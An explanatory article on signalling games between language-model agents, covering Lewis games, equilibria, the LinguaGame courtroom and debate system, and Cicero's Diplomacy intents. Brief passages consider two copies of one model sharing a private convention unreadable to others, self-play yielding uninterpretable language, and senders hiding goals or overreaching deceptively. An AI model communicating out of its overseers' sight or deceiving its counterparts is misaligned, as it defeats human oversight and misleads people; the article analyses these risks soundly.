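# Signalling games between language-model agents: how a sender conveys a hidden intent and a receiver infers it

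## Signalling games and why success depends on both players

A signalling game is a model of communication between two players. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message, and has to infer what the sender knows or act on a guess. The philosopher David Lewis set out the simplest version in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how marks and noises with no meaning of their own could come to have one. Economists built a separate line of work from the 1970s on, starting from cases like an employer who infers something about a job applicant's ability from her education. More recently, researchers have put language models in both roles. (A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations.) The messages are then ordinary sentences, and the hidden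 thing is often the sender's intent, meaning what the sender is trying to do with the sentence.

### Lewis's game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's own example, the lantern signal of the American Revolution. A sexton can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea, but Paul Revere, who has to spread the right warning, cannot. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Revere goes home, warns of a land attack or warns of a sea attack. Two lanterns have no inherent connection to the sea, so the signal works only because both men attach the same meaning to it.

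*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) breaks the game into four steps. First, nature, the game theorist's name for chance, draws a state of the world, which the sender observes. The sender then picks a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks an act. Finally, both players receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In the usual version, exactly one act fits each state, and both players receive 1 if the act fits and 0 if it does not. Hu and colleagues add that the act then amounts to an interpretation of the state. For example, warning of an attack by sea is equivalent to concluding that the troops are coming by sea. The game therefore carries over easily to intents. Nature draws an intent, the sender picks a sentence, the receiver names an intent, and both score if it matches the one drawn.

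Three terms describe such a game. The prior is the probability of each intent before anyone has spoken. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice: for the sender, of each message given an intent; for the receiver, of each interpretation given a message. (Game theorists usually call this a strategy. In work on dialogue that word often means how a speaker carries out an intent in words, which is a different thing.) A player's utility is the number that the theorist supposes the player to be maximising. When both players receive 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, their expected utility is simply the probability of a match:

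$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{i}\sum_{m} p(i)\;\pi_S(m\mid i)\;\pi_R(i\mid m)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the prior probability of intent $i$, $\pi_S(m\mid i)$ is the probability that the sender chooses message $m$ when it has that intent, and $\pi_R(i\mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver reads $m$ as $i$. Each term is the probability that the sender has intent $i$, sends $m$, and the receiver reads it as $i$. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) also define expected utility as an average over the prior and both policies, but their version can include a penalty for some utterances, such as long ones.

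The formula depends on the sender's and receiver's policies only through their product, which makes it hard to separate how well the sender communicates from how well the receiver interprets.

### To stall or to settle

Suppose one company's negotiating agent writes to another's. The sender intends either to stall or to settle, each with probability one half, and has two messages available: "we need more time" and "we can sign this week". It sends the message about time with probability 0.9 when it is stalling and 0.2 when it is settling. (Even a party that means to settle may have lawyers on holiday.)

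Suppose a receiver reads each message the natural way with probability 0.9, taking a request for time as stalling and an offer to sign as a wish to settle. The receiver can infer the intent correctly in four ways. The sender is stalling, asks for time and is read the natural way with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The sender is stalling, offers to sign and is read the unnatural way with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The sender means to settle, asks for time and is read the unnatural way with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.010. The sender means to settle, offers to sign and is read the natural way with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.360. In total, the receiver infers the intent correctly 78% of the time.

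With the same sender, the success rate changes with the receiver. A receiver that ignores the message and flips a coin succeeds 50% of the time. A receiver that reverses the readings, taking each message the natural way with probability only 0.1, succeeds 22% of the time. A receiver that always picks the likelier intent succeeds 85% of the time. The first row of this table gives these figures, and the other rows pair the same receivers with different senders.

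| Sender's policy | Receiver reads naturally with probability 0.9 | Receiver guesses | Receiver reads naturally with probability 0.1 | Receiver always reads naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for time: 0.9 if stalling, 0.2 if settling | 78% | 50% | 22% | 85% |
| Asks for time only and always when stalling | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Asks for time: 0.1 if stalling, 0.8 if settling | 22% | 50% | 78% | 15% |
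| Speaks alike under both intents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Success rates vary within each row and each column, so neither a sender nor a receiver has a single score of its own. The sender in the second row follows its code without error and can still end up at 10%. For the first sender, 85% is a useful ceiling, since no receiver can do better with its messages. But treating it as the sender's own score assumes a receiver who knows the sender's habits and the prior and uses both perfectly, and whether the actual receiver does so is usually in doubt.

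The last row is different because the sender alone determines the score. If each message is equally probable under both intents, the messages carry no information, and every receiver scores 50% when the intents are equally likely. Similarly, in the column for the guessing receiver, even a clear sender cannot improve the score, because the receiver ignores the messages.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar game with two equally likely sender types, two messages and a payoff of 2 for a match. A sender who always matches its message to its type earns an average of 2, 1 or 0, depending on the receiver.

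### Equilibria, informative and otherwise

If neither policy has a score of its own, the natural thing to study is the pair. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing its own alone. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, writes out what this requires. The sender gives positive probability only to messages that do best against the receiver's policy. The receiver works out, from the prior and the sender's policy, how likely each intent is once a message has come in, and gives positive probability only to responses that do best on those odds. The odds come from Bayes' rule:

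$$P(i\mid m)=\frac{p(i)\,\pi_S(m\mid i)}{\sum_{i'}p(i')\,\pi_S(m\mid i')}$$

In the negotiation, a request for more time comes from a stalling sender with probability 0.45/0.55, about 82%, and an offer to sign comes from a settling one with probability 0.40/0.45, about 89%. The best receiver therefore always takes the natural reading. (It should not match its answers to the odds. A receiver who answers "stalling" to 82% of requests for time, and "settling" to 89% of offers to sign, has perfectly calibrated beliefs and scores about 75%, ten points below the one who always picks the likelier intent.)

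The resulting pair of strategies succeeds 85% of the time but is still not an equilibrium. If the receiver always reads messages naturally, the sender does better by eliminating its slips, so that it asks for time whenever it is stalling and never otherwise. Both players then reach 100%, and neither can improve. Sobel calls an equilibrium separating when different types of sender never send the same message, so the receiver can recover the hidden information completely.

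At the other end are equilibria in which messages convey no information. In a pooling equilibrium, every type of sender sends the same message with certainty. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's policy doesn't depend on what it knows, and the receiver's doesn't depend on what it hears. The sender may still use several messages, but it chooses among them at random. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, explains that these equilibria are stable because a receiver who learns nothing from the message can do no better than bet on the most probable state, and a sender whose message makes no difference gains nothing by changing it. Each policy is a best reply to the other, although both players would prefer a different equilibrium. According to Sobel (2007), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, games where messages cost nothing to send always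 have a babbling equilibrium and typically have several equilibria. Finding that two policies are in equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the players communicate.

When one intent is much more common than the other, the receiver has more reason to ignore the messages. The original sender asks for time with probability 0.9 when stalling and 0.2 when settling. If 90% of senders are stalling, the probability that a sender is stalling and offers to sign this week is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that it is settling and makes the same offer is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The receiver should therefore guess stalling even after hearing the offer. It is right 90% of the time if it ignores the messages and 89% if it takes them at face value. The messages still carry some information, but not enough to change the receiver's best guess, so its 90% success rate doesn't reflect any communication.

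Players can also settle into partial pooling, where some states share a signal and others have their own. In a three-state game that Skyrms describes, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and a second for both state 2 and state 3, and never uses the third. The receiver acts correctly on the first signal and chooses the act for state 3 on the second. If the states are equally likely, the players succeed two times in three. Neither can improve alone. The sender could use the third signal to separate states 2 and 3, but the receiver would respond to it just as it responds to the second. Partial pooling matters for intents because a realistic list has more than two, and a pair of players can do well overall without ever telling two neighbouring intents apart.

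### Several conventions, all equally good

The reversed receiver scored very poorly in the first row of the table. In the third row, where the sender has also swapped its messages, it scores 78%, the same as the natural receiver scored with the original sender. If neither player slips, the swapped pair scores 100%. "We can sign this week" could signal a stall and "we need more time" a settlement, and the payoffs would be the same as with the usual meanings, as long as both players use the same meanings.

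In Lewis's account of convention, a signalling system is a pair of policies that transmits the state perfectly. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows the two signalling systems possible in the smallest game. With three states and three signals there are six, because reshuffling the signals doesn't change the payoff. Gordon and colleagues call this message indeterminacy and point out that it is often harmless, as when a white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw but each audience picks out the same houses. It becomes a problem when the two players don't know which convention they are using. In one equilibrium of Gordon and colleagues' two-message game, the sender picks one of the two perfect codes by a fair coin toss and the receiver tosses a coin of its own, so the players match half the time even though every message follows a perfect code.

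Players who start without a language can develop a shared code through repetition. In the usual model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls for the possible signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls for the possible acts. Each player draws a ball at random and, after a success, adds another of the same kind to that urn. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process leads to a perfect code. For larger games, Hu and colleagues prove that it has a positive probability of settling on codes that permanently keep synonyms and ambiguous signals. One code they illustrate reaches only 80% of the best possible success rate.

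### When the messages are sentences

Two language models negotiating in English do not start from empty urns. The words already mean something to both, and this removes much of the arbitrariness. Jacob and colleagues illustrate it with colour terms. A speaker wants to pick out a bluish purple next to another shade. Game theory permits an equilibrium in which the speaker calls the target "blue" and the other shade "purple", and equally one in which the target is "purple" and the other shade "green". English speakers would find the second bizarre. What rules it out is what Jacob and colleagues call default semantics, the players' prior expectations about how people use and interpret the words, and it can do so between strangers who have never played before. (How to build those expectations into the choice among conventions is a matter of computation.)

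Some of this remains even when experimenters don't let the agents use words. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents play Lewis's game with constrained signals that have no agreed meanings at the start, and they have to converge through repeated rounds. But the objects have familiar features and the models have learned from ordinary text, so the agents start with more than Lewis's players did. They are inventing labels for a space of meanings that already has a structure.

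Shared meanings do not guarantee that the receiver will infer the sender's intent. Gordon and colleagues build a version of their game in which both players must respect a common order on the messages, so that a higher message never stands for a lower type. This eliminates the reversed convention, but not the equilibria in which the receiver ignores every message. Ruling those out takes a further argument about which policies a sensible player would reject. What a sentence literally means can also differ from what it conveys in a given exchange. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) uses the term "meaning in use" for the information that a message conveys together with the action it induces. For example, "we need more time" is literally a claim about time, but to recognize it as a stall, the receiver also has to know who tends to say it and when.

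The second change is that the set of messages has no practical limit. Nobody can compute the success formula's sum over all English sentences, so researchers use a shortlist. In *LinguaGame* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulated courtroom proceedings and debates, the sender generates three candidate sentences at each turn. A success rate computed this way applies only to those candidates. If all three are vague, even the best pair of policies may convey little, and a sentence outside the list might have done better.

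An open-ended language also has an advantage. In Lewis's game, a signal that no sender uses means nothing, so it stays unused, but a receiver who knows English can usually understand a new sentence at once. The economist Joseph Farrell built a theory on this in 1993. His abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, says that with a common language "only credibility restricts communication". If every sender in the negotiation had fallen into the habit of asking for more time, one who really wanted to settle could write "we can sign this week", and a receiver willing to believe it would understand.

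Finally, both players may be the same model. Ye and colleagues derive the sender's and receiver's policies from one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. A model may still need a convention with itself, as a person can. *Convention for One* (2026) quotes the philosopher Andrei Marmor's objection that, for people, coordination problems arise because we are ignorant of what others do, and nobody is ignorant of their own past behaviour in that way. A counterexample is a woman called Kate, who wakes at night, takes a pill, and turns the medicine bottle upside down so that she will know in the morning. Earlier Kate is the sender and later Kate is the receiver. Upside down means "taken" only because she decided so, and the opposite would have worked equally well.

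When two copies of a language model play a signalling game, only the sender has the intent in its input, but both share the same habits of phrasing and interpretation. These shared habits could help them understand each other without helping the sender convey its intent to anyone else. In the extreme case, two copies that both treated "we can sign this week" as a stall and "we need more time" as a settlement would score 100% together and 0% with a counterpart who followed the ordinary convention. This is a logical possibility, not a finding about any particular model. Ruling it out requires testing the sender with a different receiver, because the copies could succeed together either way.

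### Three things a message can hide

So far, the hidden information has been either a state of the world or an intent. The formula treats these alike, but inferring one is different from inferring the other, and there is a third kind that differs from both.

The hidden information that a receiver infers from a message can be a fact about the state of the world. Revere knows that the sexton means to inform him and wants the warning to be correct, so he only needs to learn whether the troops are coming by sea.

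In a signalling game, the hidden information can also be the purpose of an utterance. In one of Ye and colleagues' simulated trials, the defendant's side argues that the medical expense receipts are not legally valid. The receiver has the same factual record of the case as every other participant, but it must infer that the speaker is verifying evidence by challenging its legality. The researchers call verifying the evidence the intent and challenging its legality the strategy, and the receiver picks both from lists fixed in advance.

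A sender can also hide a private goal, which is an outcome the sender wants without the receiver knowing. For example, an adviser might tell a buyer that the second of two suppliers is more reliable. The buyer can tell that this is a recommendation and might be able to check the reliability figures, but cannot see whether the adviser wants the buyer to get good service or wants the second supplier to get the contract. An adviser who wants the second supplier to get the contract would lose if the buyer inferred that goal, so a utility that rewards both players for a correct inference no longer fits.

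The stalling negotiator belongs with the courtroom lawyer, although the case is easily confused with the other two. Stalling is something a sender does with a message. A company that wants the best price may stall this week and settle the next without changing its goal. Two companies may also both stall with different goals, one waiting for a better offer and the other hoping the talks collapse. Whether a better offer exists is a question of fact. A receiver who correctly concludes that the other side is stalling has learned the purpose of the message, but still doesn't know whether there is a rival bidder or whether the other side wants a deal.

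## Defining the hidden intent and building the two players

A signalling game about the purpose of an utterance requires a list of purposes the speaker could have. Ye and colleagues wrote down such purposes in January 2026 for two settings, a simulated civil trial under Chinese law and a debate about a controversial proposition, such as whether abortion should be legal. Their system, LinguaGame, plays a separate signalling game before every turn, with the agent about to speak as the sender and the agent due to reply as the receiver. The system keeps only one utterance from each game and uses it as the sender's turn.

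### What a speaker does with a sentence

LinguaGame takes its idea of an intent from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed in the middle of the twentieth century. They observed that the content of a sentence does not determine what someone is doing by uttering it. For example, "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat (*Speech Acts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Austin called this aspect of an utterance its illocutionary force.

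A list of intents has to describe the force of an utterance, meaning what the speaker does in saying it, rather than its effect on the listener. Urging someone to shut the door is a speech act, while persuading them to shut it is an effect that the urging may or may not have. One test is whether a speaker can do the thing by saying so: "I hereby urge you" works, but "I hereby persuade you" does not. The list has to leave out effects because a listener can recognise an intent without being affected by it, as when an opposing lawyer recognises an attempt at refutation without feeling refuted.

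Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) argued that telling someone something succeeds as soon as the listener recognises what the speaker is trying to tell them. If that is right, recognition is the natural thing for a game to reward. But the claim has counterexamples. If a dying uncle is visibly trying to leave his fortune to a relative but dies before he gets the words out, the relative inherits nothing. Similarly, if a defence lawyer stands up and says only "about those receipts", there may be no doubt that an objection is coming, but no objection is on the record. A game that rewards only correct inference could score this fragment as highly as a complete objection.

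### The inventories

For the trial, Ye and colleagues consulted practising Chinese judges and lawyers to define nine intents and twelve verbal strategies for carrying them out.

| Intent | What the speaker is doing | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting | Presenting claims, legal arguments or motions | Well-grounded claim; strategic overreach |
| Proceeding | Directing the order of the proceedings | None |
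| Presenting | Introducing an item of evidence | None |
| Verifying | Approving or challenging the opponent's evidence | Approving; challenging relevance, legality, procedural compliance, authenticity or redundancy |
| Asserting | Stating something as true or valid | None |
| Questioning | Seeking information, or challenging a statement by asking about it | None |
| Proving | Backing a claim with reasoning, law or evidence | Factual justification; legal grounding |
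| Refuting | Countering or disproving a claim | Fact-based rebuttal; legal-based rebuttal |
| Ruling | Delivering a formal decision | None |

The researchers added strategies only to the four intents that a speaker could pursue in substantially different ways. With the other five intents counted as one option each, a speaker in court has 17 options.

The debate inventory has six intents (claiming, challenging, counter-arguing, clarifying, conceding and summarising) and eight strategies, which follow a published catalogue of argumentation schemes, or common patterns of argument. A debater can claim or challenge by logical reasoning, evidence, an appeal to values or an analogy. A challenger can also point out a logical flaw or attack a source, and a counter-arguer can offer an alternative explanation or redirect the discussion. The other three intents count as one option each, which brings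 the total to 15.

Defining the lists took around two hours per setting. This is cheap, and it supports the researchers' claim that others could adapt the method to a new kind of conversation. It also leaves some loose edges. Questioning covers challenging a statement through inquiry, so a hostile question about a piece of evidence could be Questioning or Verifying. (The trouble is an old one. Searle complained that Austin's own five categories of speech act overlapped, with "describe" turning up in two of them.)

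### One turn of the trial

Language models play the judge, the plaintiff's lawyer and the defendant's lawyer in the simulated trial. It runs through five stages, from the presentation of evidence to the judgment. The case comes from a real written judgment by a Chinese court, and all three agents receive the same material about it. They also see everything said in the current stage and a summary of the earlier ones. The judge decides who speaks next.

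Ye and colleagues illustrate the game with the dispute over medical expense receipts. On the defence lawyer's turn, the model first receives a numbered list of intents with descriptions and an instruction to reply with only a single digit. It might answer with the number for Verifying and then select the strategy of challenging legality.

The researchers use both the digit the model wrote and the probability it gave to every digit it could have written as its next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). LinguaGame computes the prior from these probabilities, which show how close the model came to choosing each of the other intents. If the digit for Verifying had probability 0.7 and the digit for Refuting 0.2, those would be the prior probabilities of the two intents. The prior describes how likely one model was to choose each intent at one point in one trial, and it doesn't estimate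 how often real lawyers verify or refute.

Next, the model receives the chosen intent and strategy and writes three candidate utterances in a single reply. In the illustration, one candidate raises no objection to the receipts, one contends that they are not legally valid, and one suggests that someone may have obtained them by stealing. The sender's initial policy comes from the probability of each candidate's text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice the program adds up the logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

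$$\pi_S^0(m\mid i,s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_k \log P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},\,i,s,c)\Big)$$

Here $m$ is a candidate with tokens $t_1, t_2$ and so on, $i$ and $s$ are the intent and strategy, and $c$ is the conversation so far. The $\propto$ means that the program rescales the three candidates' probabilities to add up to one. In the illustration, these probabilities start at 0.2 for raising no objection, 0.3 for contesting validity and 0.5 for suggesting theft.

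The receiver is built from another prompt, which gives a model the conversation, one candidate utterance and the numbered list of intents, and asks which intent most likely lies behind the utterance. The model again replies with a single digit, and the probabilities of the possible digits become the receiver's initial policy for that candidate. The receiver then infers the strategy separately.

From here on, LinguaGame needs no more calls to the model. It adjusts the two policies to each other, which in the illustration moves the sender's probabilities to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The lawyer then contests the validity of the receipts. The system adds that utterance to the transcript and discards the other candidates, the intent and the inferences, so no agent carries knowledge of them into the next turn.

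The suggestion of theft fits the definition of challenging legality, which includes arguing that someone obtained evidence illegally. It might still lose because a listener could take it as a bare accusation, which would be Asserting. The candidate that raises no objection does the opposite of what the prompt asked for, yet its intent is still Verifying, since that category includes approving the evidence. Only the strategy distinguishes acceptance from challenge, so a receiver could get this candidate's intent right and miss that the lawyer had just conceded the point.

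### What the probabilities leave out

The single-digit format makes intents simple to score because every option has the same length. Because numbering starts at 1, the format allows at most nine intents, which is the number in the court inventory.

Candidate utterances differ in length, and adding up log-probabilities favours the short ones because each extra token multiplies the utterance's probability by a number below one. LinguaGame's courtroom utterances average 70 tokens. If one candidate has 60 tokens, another has 80, and every token has a probability of 0.6, the two are equally predictable per token. But the shorter one is about 27,000 times as probable, so after rescaling it gets nearly all of the probability in the initial policy. How much this advantage affects the final choice depends on how closely the later computation keeps the sender to its initial policy. Averaging the log-probabilities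 over the tokens would give the two candidates equal scores, but a lawyer could then raise a candidate's score by padding it with predictable stock phrases.

The candidates also come from one reply. If the program takes the probabilities from that reply, the third candidate's score depends on the two before it. After two formal objections, the model may assign a third a higher probability, or a lower one if it is varying its wording. Scoring each candidate as if it were the only one would remove the effect of the order.

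All three candidates also come from a prompt that names the true intent, which is odd. In Lewis's game, senders with different information choose from the same set of messages, and the receiver learns from the differences in their choices. To compute the receiver's policy, LinguaGame also needs the probability of each candidate under other intents, such as Questioning. The probabilities under each intent must add up to one, so under Questioning they are divided among three utterances about the receipts, even though none is a question and a questioning lawyer would be unlikely to use any of them. The rescaling removes the most useful information, which is how unlikely all three are under Questioning. Only the receiver's prompt can restore it, because there a model reads the utterance and gives Questioning a low probability.

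The receiver's prompt includes the conversation so far, so the receiver's probabilities reflect both the utterance and what came before it. If the judge has just asked the defence whether it accepts the receipts, Verifying is the obvious next move even before the receiver sees the reply. Running the same prompt without the utterance would show how much the receiver can infer from the conversation alone.

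### The receiver is told part of the answer

The receiver chooses an intent from the whole list, but it then chooses a strategy only from those that belong to the sender's true intent. In the example, it chooses from the six strategies for Verifying even if it has inferred a different intent. Ye and colleagues state this restriction in a footnote and in their formulas. They use it to preserve the relation between intents and strategies without the complexity of inferring both together.

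This gives the receiver information that the utterance was supposed to convey. A receiver guessing at random among all twelve court strategies would be right one time in twelve. Knowing that the intent is Verifying would raise this to one in six, and knowing that it is Submitting, Proving or Refuting would raise it to one in two.

The leak also hides strategy errors that result from misreading the intent. Suppose the receiver gets the message that the receipts are not legally valid and takes this as Refuting. Without the leak, it would then choose between a fact-based and a legal-based rebuttal, and both would be wrong. In LinguaGame it chooses from the Verifying list, where challenging legality is an easy pick. Suppose it gives Verifying a probability of 0.4 and, given the Verifying list, gives challenging legality a probability of 0.9. The game credits it with 0.9 for the strategy, but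 the probability that it would have found both the intent and the strategy without the leak is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The system discards the inferences, so none of this reaches the other lawyer in the dialogue. The leak does affect which utterance wins, because it favours candidates that separate the strategies within one intent and underweights those that separate similar strategies under different intents. The obvious fix is to have the receiver choose among complete options. There are 17 of them in court and 15 in a debate, so the list would be longer but still manageable, though the reply would no longer fit in one digit.

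### Coarse labels, fine labels and several at once

The label "verifying" is coarse, covering both accepting evidence and attacking it, but finer labels are harder for people to agree on. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studied messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, labelled 128 messages for eight tactics, including reasoning, apology and reassurance. Their agreement averaged 0.678 on a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Crowd workers in an earlier project had interpreted the categories differently and labelled the messages inconsistently. If experts cannot agree on which tactic a message uses, a receiver's failure to name it may be weak evidence about the message.

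Ye and colleagues need no labellers because they treat the sender's selected intent as the correct answer for each utterance. The utterance may still fail to express that intent, as the candidate that raised no objection shows.

A single intent label also can't capture an utterance that does two things at once. Searle's standard example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is both a question and a request. In court, "Do you have the originals of these receipts?" is a question and may also challenge the receipts' authenticity. If the sender had selected Verifying, a receiver that answered Questioning would be scored as wrong, even though the utterance is also a question.

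Other researchers have allowed a message to have several labels. Li and colleagues marked each tactic as present or absent, so a single message could both apologise and reassure. *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* follows an international standard for annotating dialogue, and its robot's opening line counts as both a greeting and a self-introduction. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, replaces the single label with five questions about each negotiation message, such as whether it acknowledges another player's needs and whether it makes a conditional plan. Multiple labels are difficult to use in a signalling game because eight labels that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations. The prior and both policies would need to cover all of them, unless the game treated each label as a separate thing to infer.

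A more radical option is to drop the list. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models playing the same board game describe their intents in their own words after each round of negotiation, including which agreements they mean to keep. A free description can express a plan that no short list would include, such as "support Italy this spring and attack in the autumn". But the receiver then has no fixed set of options to assign probabilities to, and somebody has to judge whether its description matches the sender's. The drawback of a fixed list is that it shows the receiver the possible intents, which a listener in a real courtroom doesn't get to see.

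### A hidden purpose with the goals in plain view

In LinguaGame's courtroom setting, only the purpose of a lawyer's next utterance is hidden, such as whether a remark about the receipts disputes their legality or leaves it unchallenged. The lawyers' broader goals are known, since each role prompt names the side the lawyer represents and both sides know that the other is trying to win. Lawyers usually want opponents and judges to recognise the purpose of their remarks, even when they disagree about the outcome, so it is reasonable for LinguaGame to reward both players when the receiver infers the intent.

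Strategic overreach, one of the intents in the inventory, does not suit a game that rewards the sender for being understood. It means presenting exaggerated or unsupported claims to test boundaries, shift the burden or influence the court, and a lawyer who does this would rather the judge believed the claim was well grounded. *Speech Acts* recounts how the philosopher Paul Grice, in 1957, distinguished telling people something from merely getting them to believe it. Someone who secretly leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene intends the police to suspect Smith but does not tell them anything, since the plan works only if they fail to notice the intention. Overreach is more like leaving the handkerchief than like making an objection. Rewarding the lawyer for being understood would encourage exaggeration that everyone recognises as exaggeration.

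### Cicero and what followed

Meta's Cicero, the best-known earlier system to build messages around an intent, used a quite different definition of the word. In 2022 it played Diplomacy, the board game in the studies above, against people online. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and no promise is binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues defined an intent as a set of planned moves for the speaker and the person addressed. A message's intent was the moves the two would most likely make if nobody said anything after it. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the intent contained both players' moves, and the message might ask Italy for support.

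To train the system, the researchers needed an intent for every message in a large archive of human games. The moves players actually made were unreliable labels, because players lie and later messages change their plans. So the researchers trained a model to predict moves from dialogue, using only exchanges that seemed truthful. The model then labelled each message with the moves it predicted as though the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, these labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. During play, a planning program supplied the intents.

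Experts then compared messages in 126 game situations. They judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model was given an intent, and 83% when it had only the board state and the dialogue. With an intent, the share of notably high-quality messages also rose from 29% to 37%. A sender that starts from an explicit intent can therefore write messages that better fit its plan, at least when the intent is as concrete as a move on a board.

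Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, such as a particular tone, but rejected them because they were harder to label and harder for the planner to choose. They acknowledged that their representation limited Cicero's ability to ask questions, explain itself or reveal information strategically. LinguaGame has an intent for asking questions, but no later event in the trial shows whether a remark was meant as Verifying or Refuting. Cicero's intents were planned moves, which anyone can compare with the moves players later make.

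The Cicero team also warned that earlier systems, which learned by playing against copies of themselves, had scored well on their tasks in language that people could not interpret. The warning applies to using one model in both roles. LinguaGame does no training, so it cannot drift that far, and its candidates are ordinary prose. But habits of phrasing shared by the sender and receiver could still make a candidate look clearer than it is. A receiver built from a different model would reduce that risk but cost more to run.

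In later work on Diplomacy, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark the moves that 8,878 utterances from human games referred to. About half of the utterances, 4,412, referred to no move. One example is "Lemme think about your idea", which might well be a stall. The team also ran 24 games between Cicero and people. Cicero won 20, but its suggestions changed a human player's planned moves only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions between humans. Cicero could state its plans clearly and urge a move without persuading the other player to make it.

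Since then, researchers have labelled the tactics in messages, as Li and colleagues did, or had the players describe their own intents, as in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. *GenCoord* (2026) reduces the need for inference. Its agents divide up a shared task in ordinary language, but put any commitment between special markers that list who will do what, and a partner accepts by referring to that proposal. The receiver therefore doesn't have to guess whether a sentence is an offer. The markers cover only commitments, though, and the agents' reasons for proposing a particular division of the work stay in the unmarked text.

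## Setting the utilities

The meaning of a message depends on what the receiver thinks the sender wants. De Jaegher and van Rooij (2011), in *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests*, imagine a dictator who may have nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, both or neither, and who can show an inspector proof about only one kind. Suppose each kind is present with probability one half, and the dictator proves that he has no nuclear weapons. If the dictator wants the inspector to reach the truth, the two can settle on a convention in which proof that he lacks one kind means that he lacks both. If the dictator wants to be cleared whatever the truth, he will offer proof about whichever kind he lacks, and the probability that he has neither is only one third.

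The designer of a signalling game has to decide what each player is trying to achieve. The designer can reward both players for the same outcome, give them directly opposing goals, or choose something in between, and the game tests a different ability in each case.

### Paying both players for a correct inference

LinguaGame gives the sender and the receiver an identical reward. Both gain when the receiver infers the intent, and both gain again when it infers the strategy:

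$$U_{\text{shared}}=\sum_{i,s}p(i,s)\sum_{m}\pi_S(m\mid i,s)\,\big[\,w\,\pi_R(i\mid m)+(1-w)\,\pi_R(s\mid m)\,\big]$$

Here $p(i,s)$ is the prior probability of an intent $i$ together with a strategy $s$, and the square bracket holds the credit for one utterance $m$. The weight $w$ is the share of the credit that comes from the intent. After trying several values in pilot experiments, Ye and colleagues set it to 0.5, or to 1 for intents such as Ruling that have no strategies. (Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from its reference policy.)

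The weight $w$ on intent can determine which utterance gets the higher reward. Suppose that after one candidate utterance the receiver would assign a probability of 0.9 to the true intent and 0.5 to the true strategy, and after another it would assign 0.6 and 0.9. With $w=0.5$ the rewards are 0.70 and 0.75, so the second candidate is better. With $w=0.8$ they are 0.82 and 0.66, so the first is better. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a high probability for the true intent can make up for a low probability for the true strategy.

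Ye and colleagues justify a shared reward in a trial by arguing that the parties, despite their opposed goals, have to cooperate on understanding each other to communicate efficiently. The argument is plausible for an objection to a receipt, because an objection that nobody notices achieves nothing.

Utilities are harder to set for questions. Suppose the defence lawyer asks on which days the claimant visited the clinic, planning to show later that the clinic was closed on the date of one receipt. If the other side recognises this plan, it will answer more carefully or withdraw the receipt. So the lawyer wants the other side to understand the question but not the reason for it.

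LinguaGame's labels avoid this problem to some extent. If the sender's selected intent is Questioning, the players earn the full reward when the receiver recognises a question, which reveals nothing the sender would want to hide. But if the selected intent is Verifying and the strategy is to challenge authenticity, the reward is higher for a candidate that makes the challenge plain, such as "the clinic was closed that day, so this receipt cannot be genuine". That would be a poor choice for a lawyer who wanted an answer before revealing the challenge. The shared reward is reasonable as long as the labels describe what an utterance openly does, but strategic overreach, which is on LinguaGame's list, does not.

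The economist Vincent Crawford has a broader complaint. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, points out that the early analyses, including Lewis's, concentrated on coordination between players with common interests, although people use communication just as much to persuade and deceive. A shared reward builds that choice into the game. It can measure how clearly a sender conveys a purpose it is willing to show, and it has no way to represent a sender with a reason to hide one. (A lawyer may also want the judge to see the point and the opponent to miss it, which calls for a game that rewards being understood by only some listeners.)

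### Charging the sender for its words

Penalizing the sender for its messages creates a small conflict of interest with the receiver. In the game that Jacob and colleagues use, the receiver earns 1 for a correct interpretation, while the sender earns 1 minus a penalty for the utterance, which might stand for length or effort. If a longer explanation would raise the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95 but add 0.1 to the sender's penalty, the receiver would prefer the longer explanation and the sender the shorter one.

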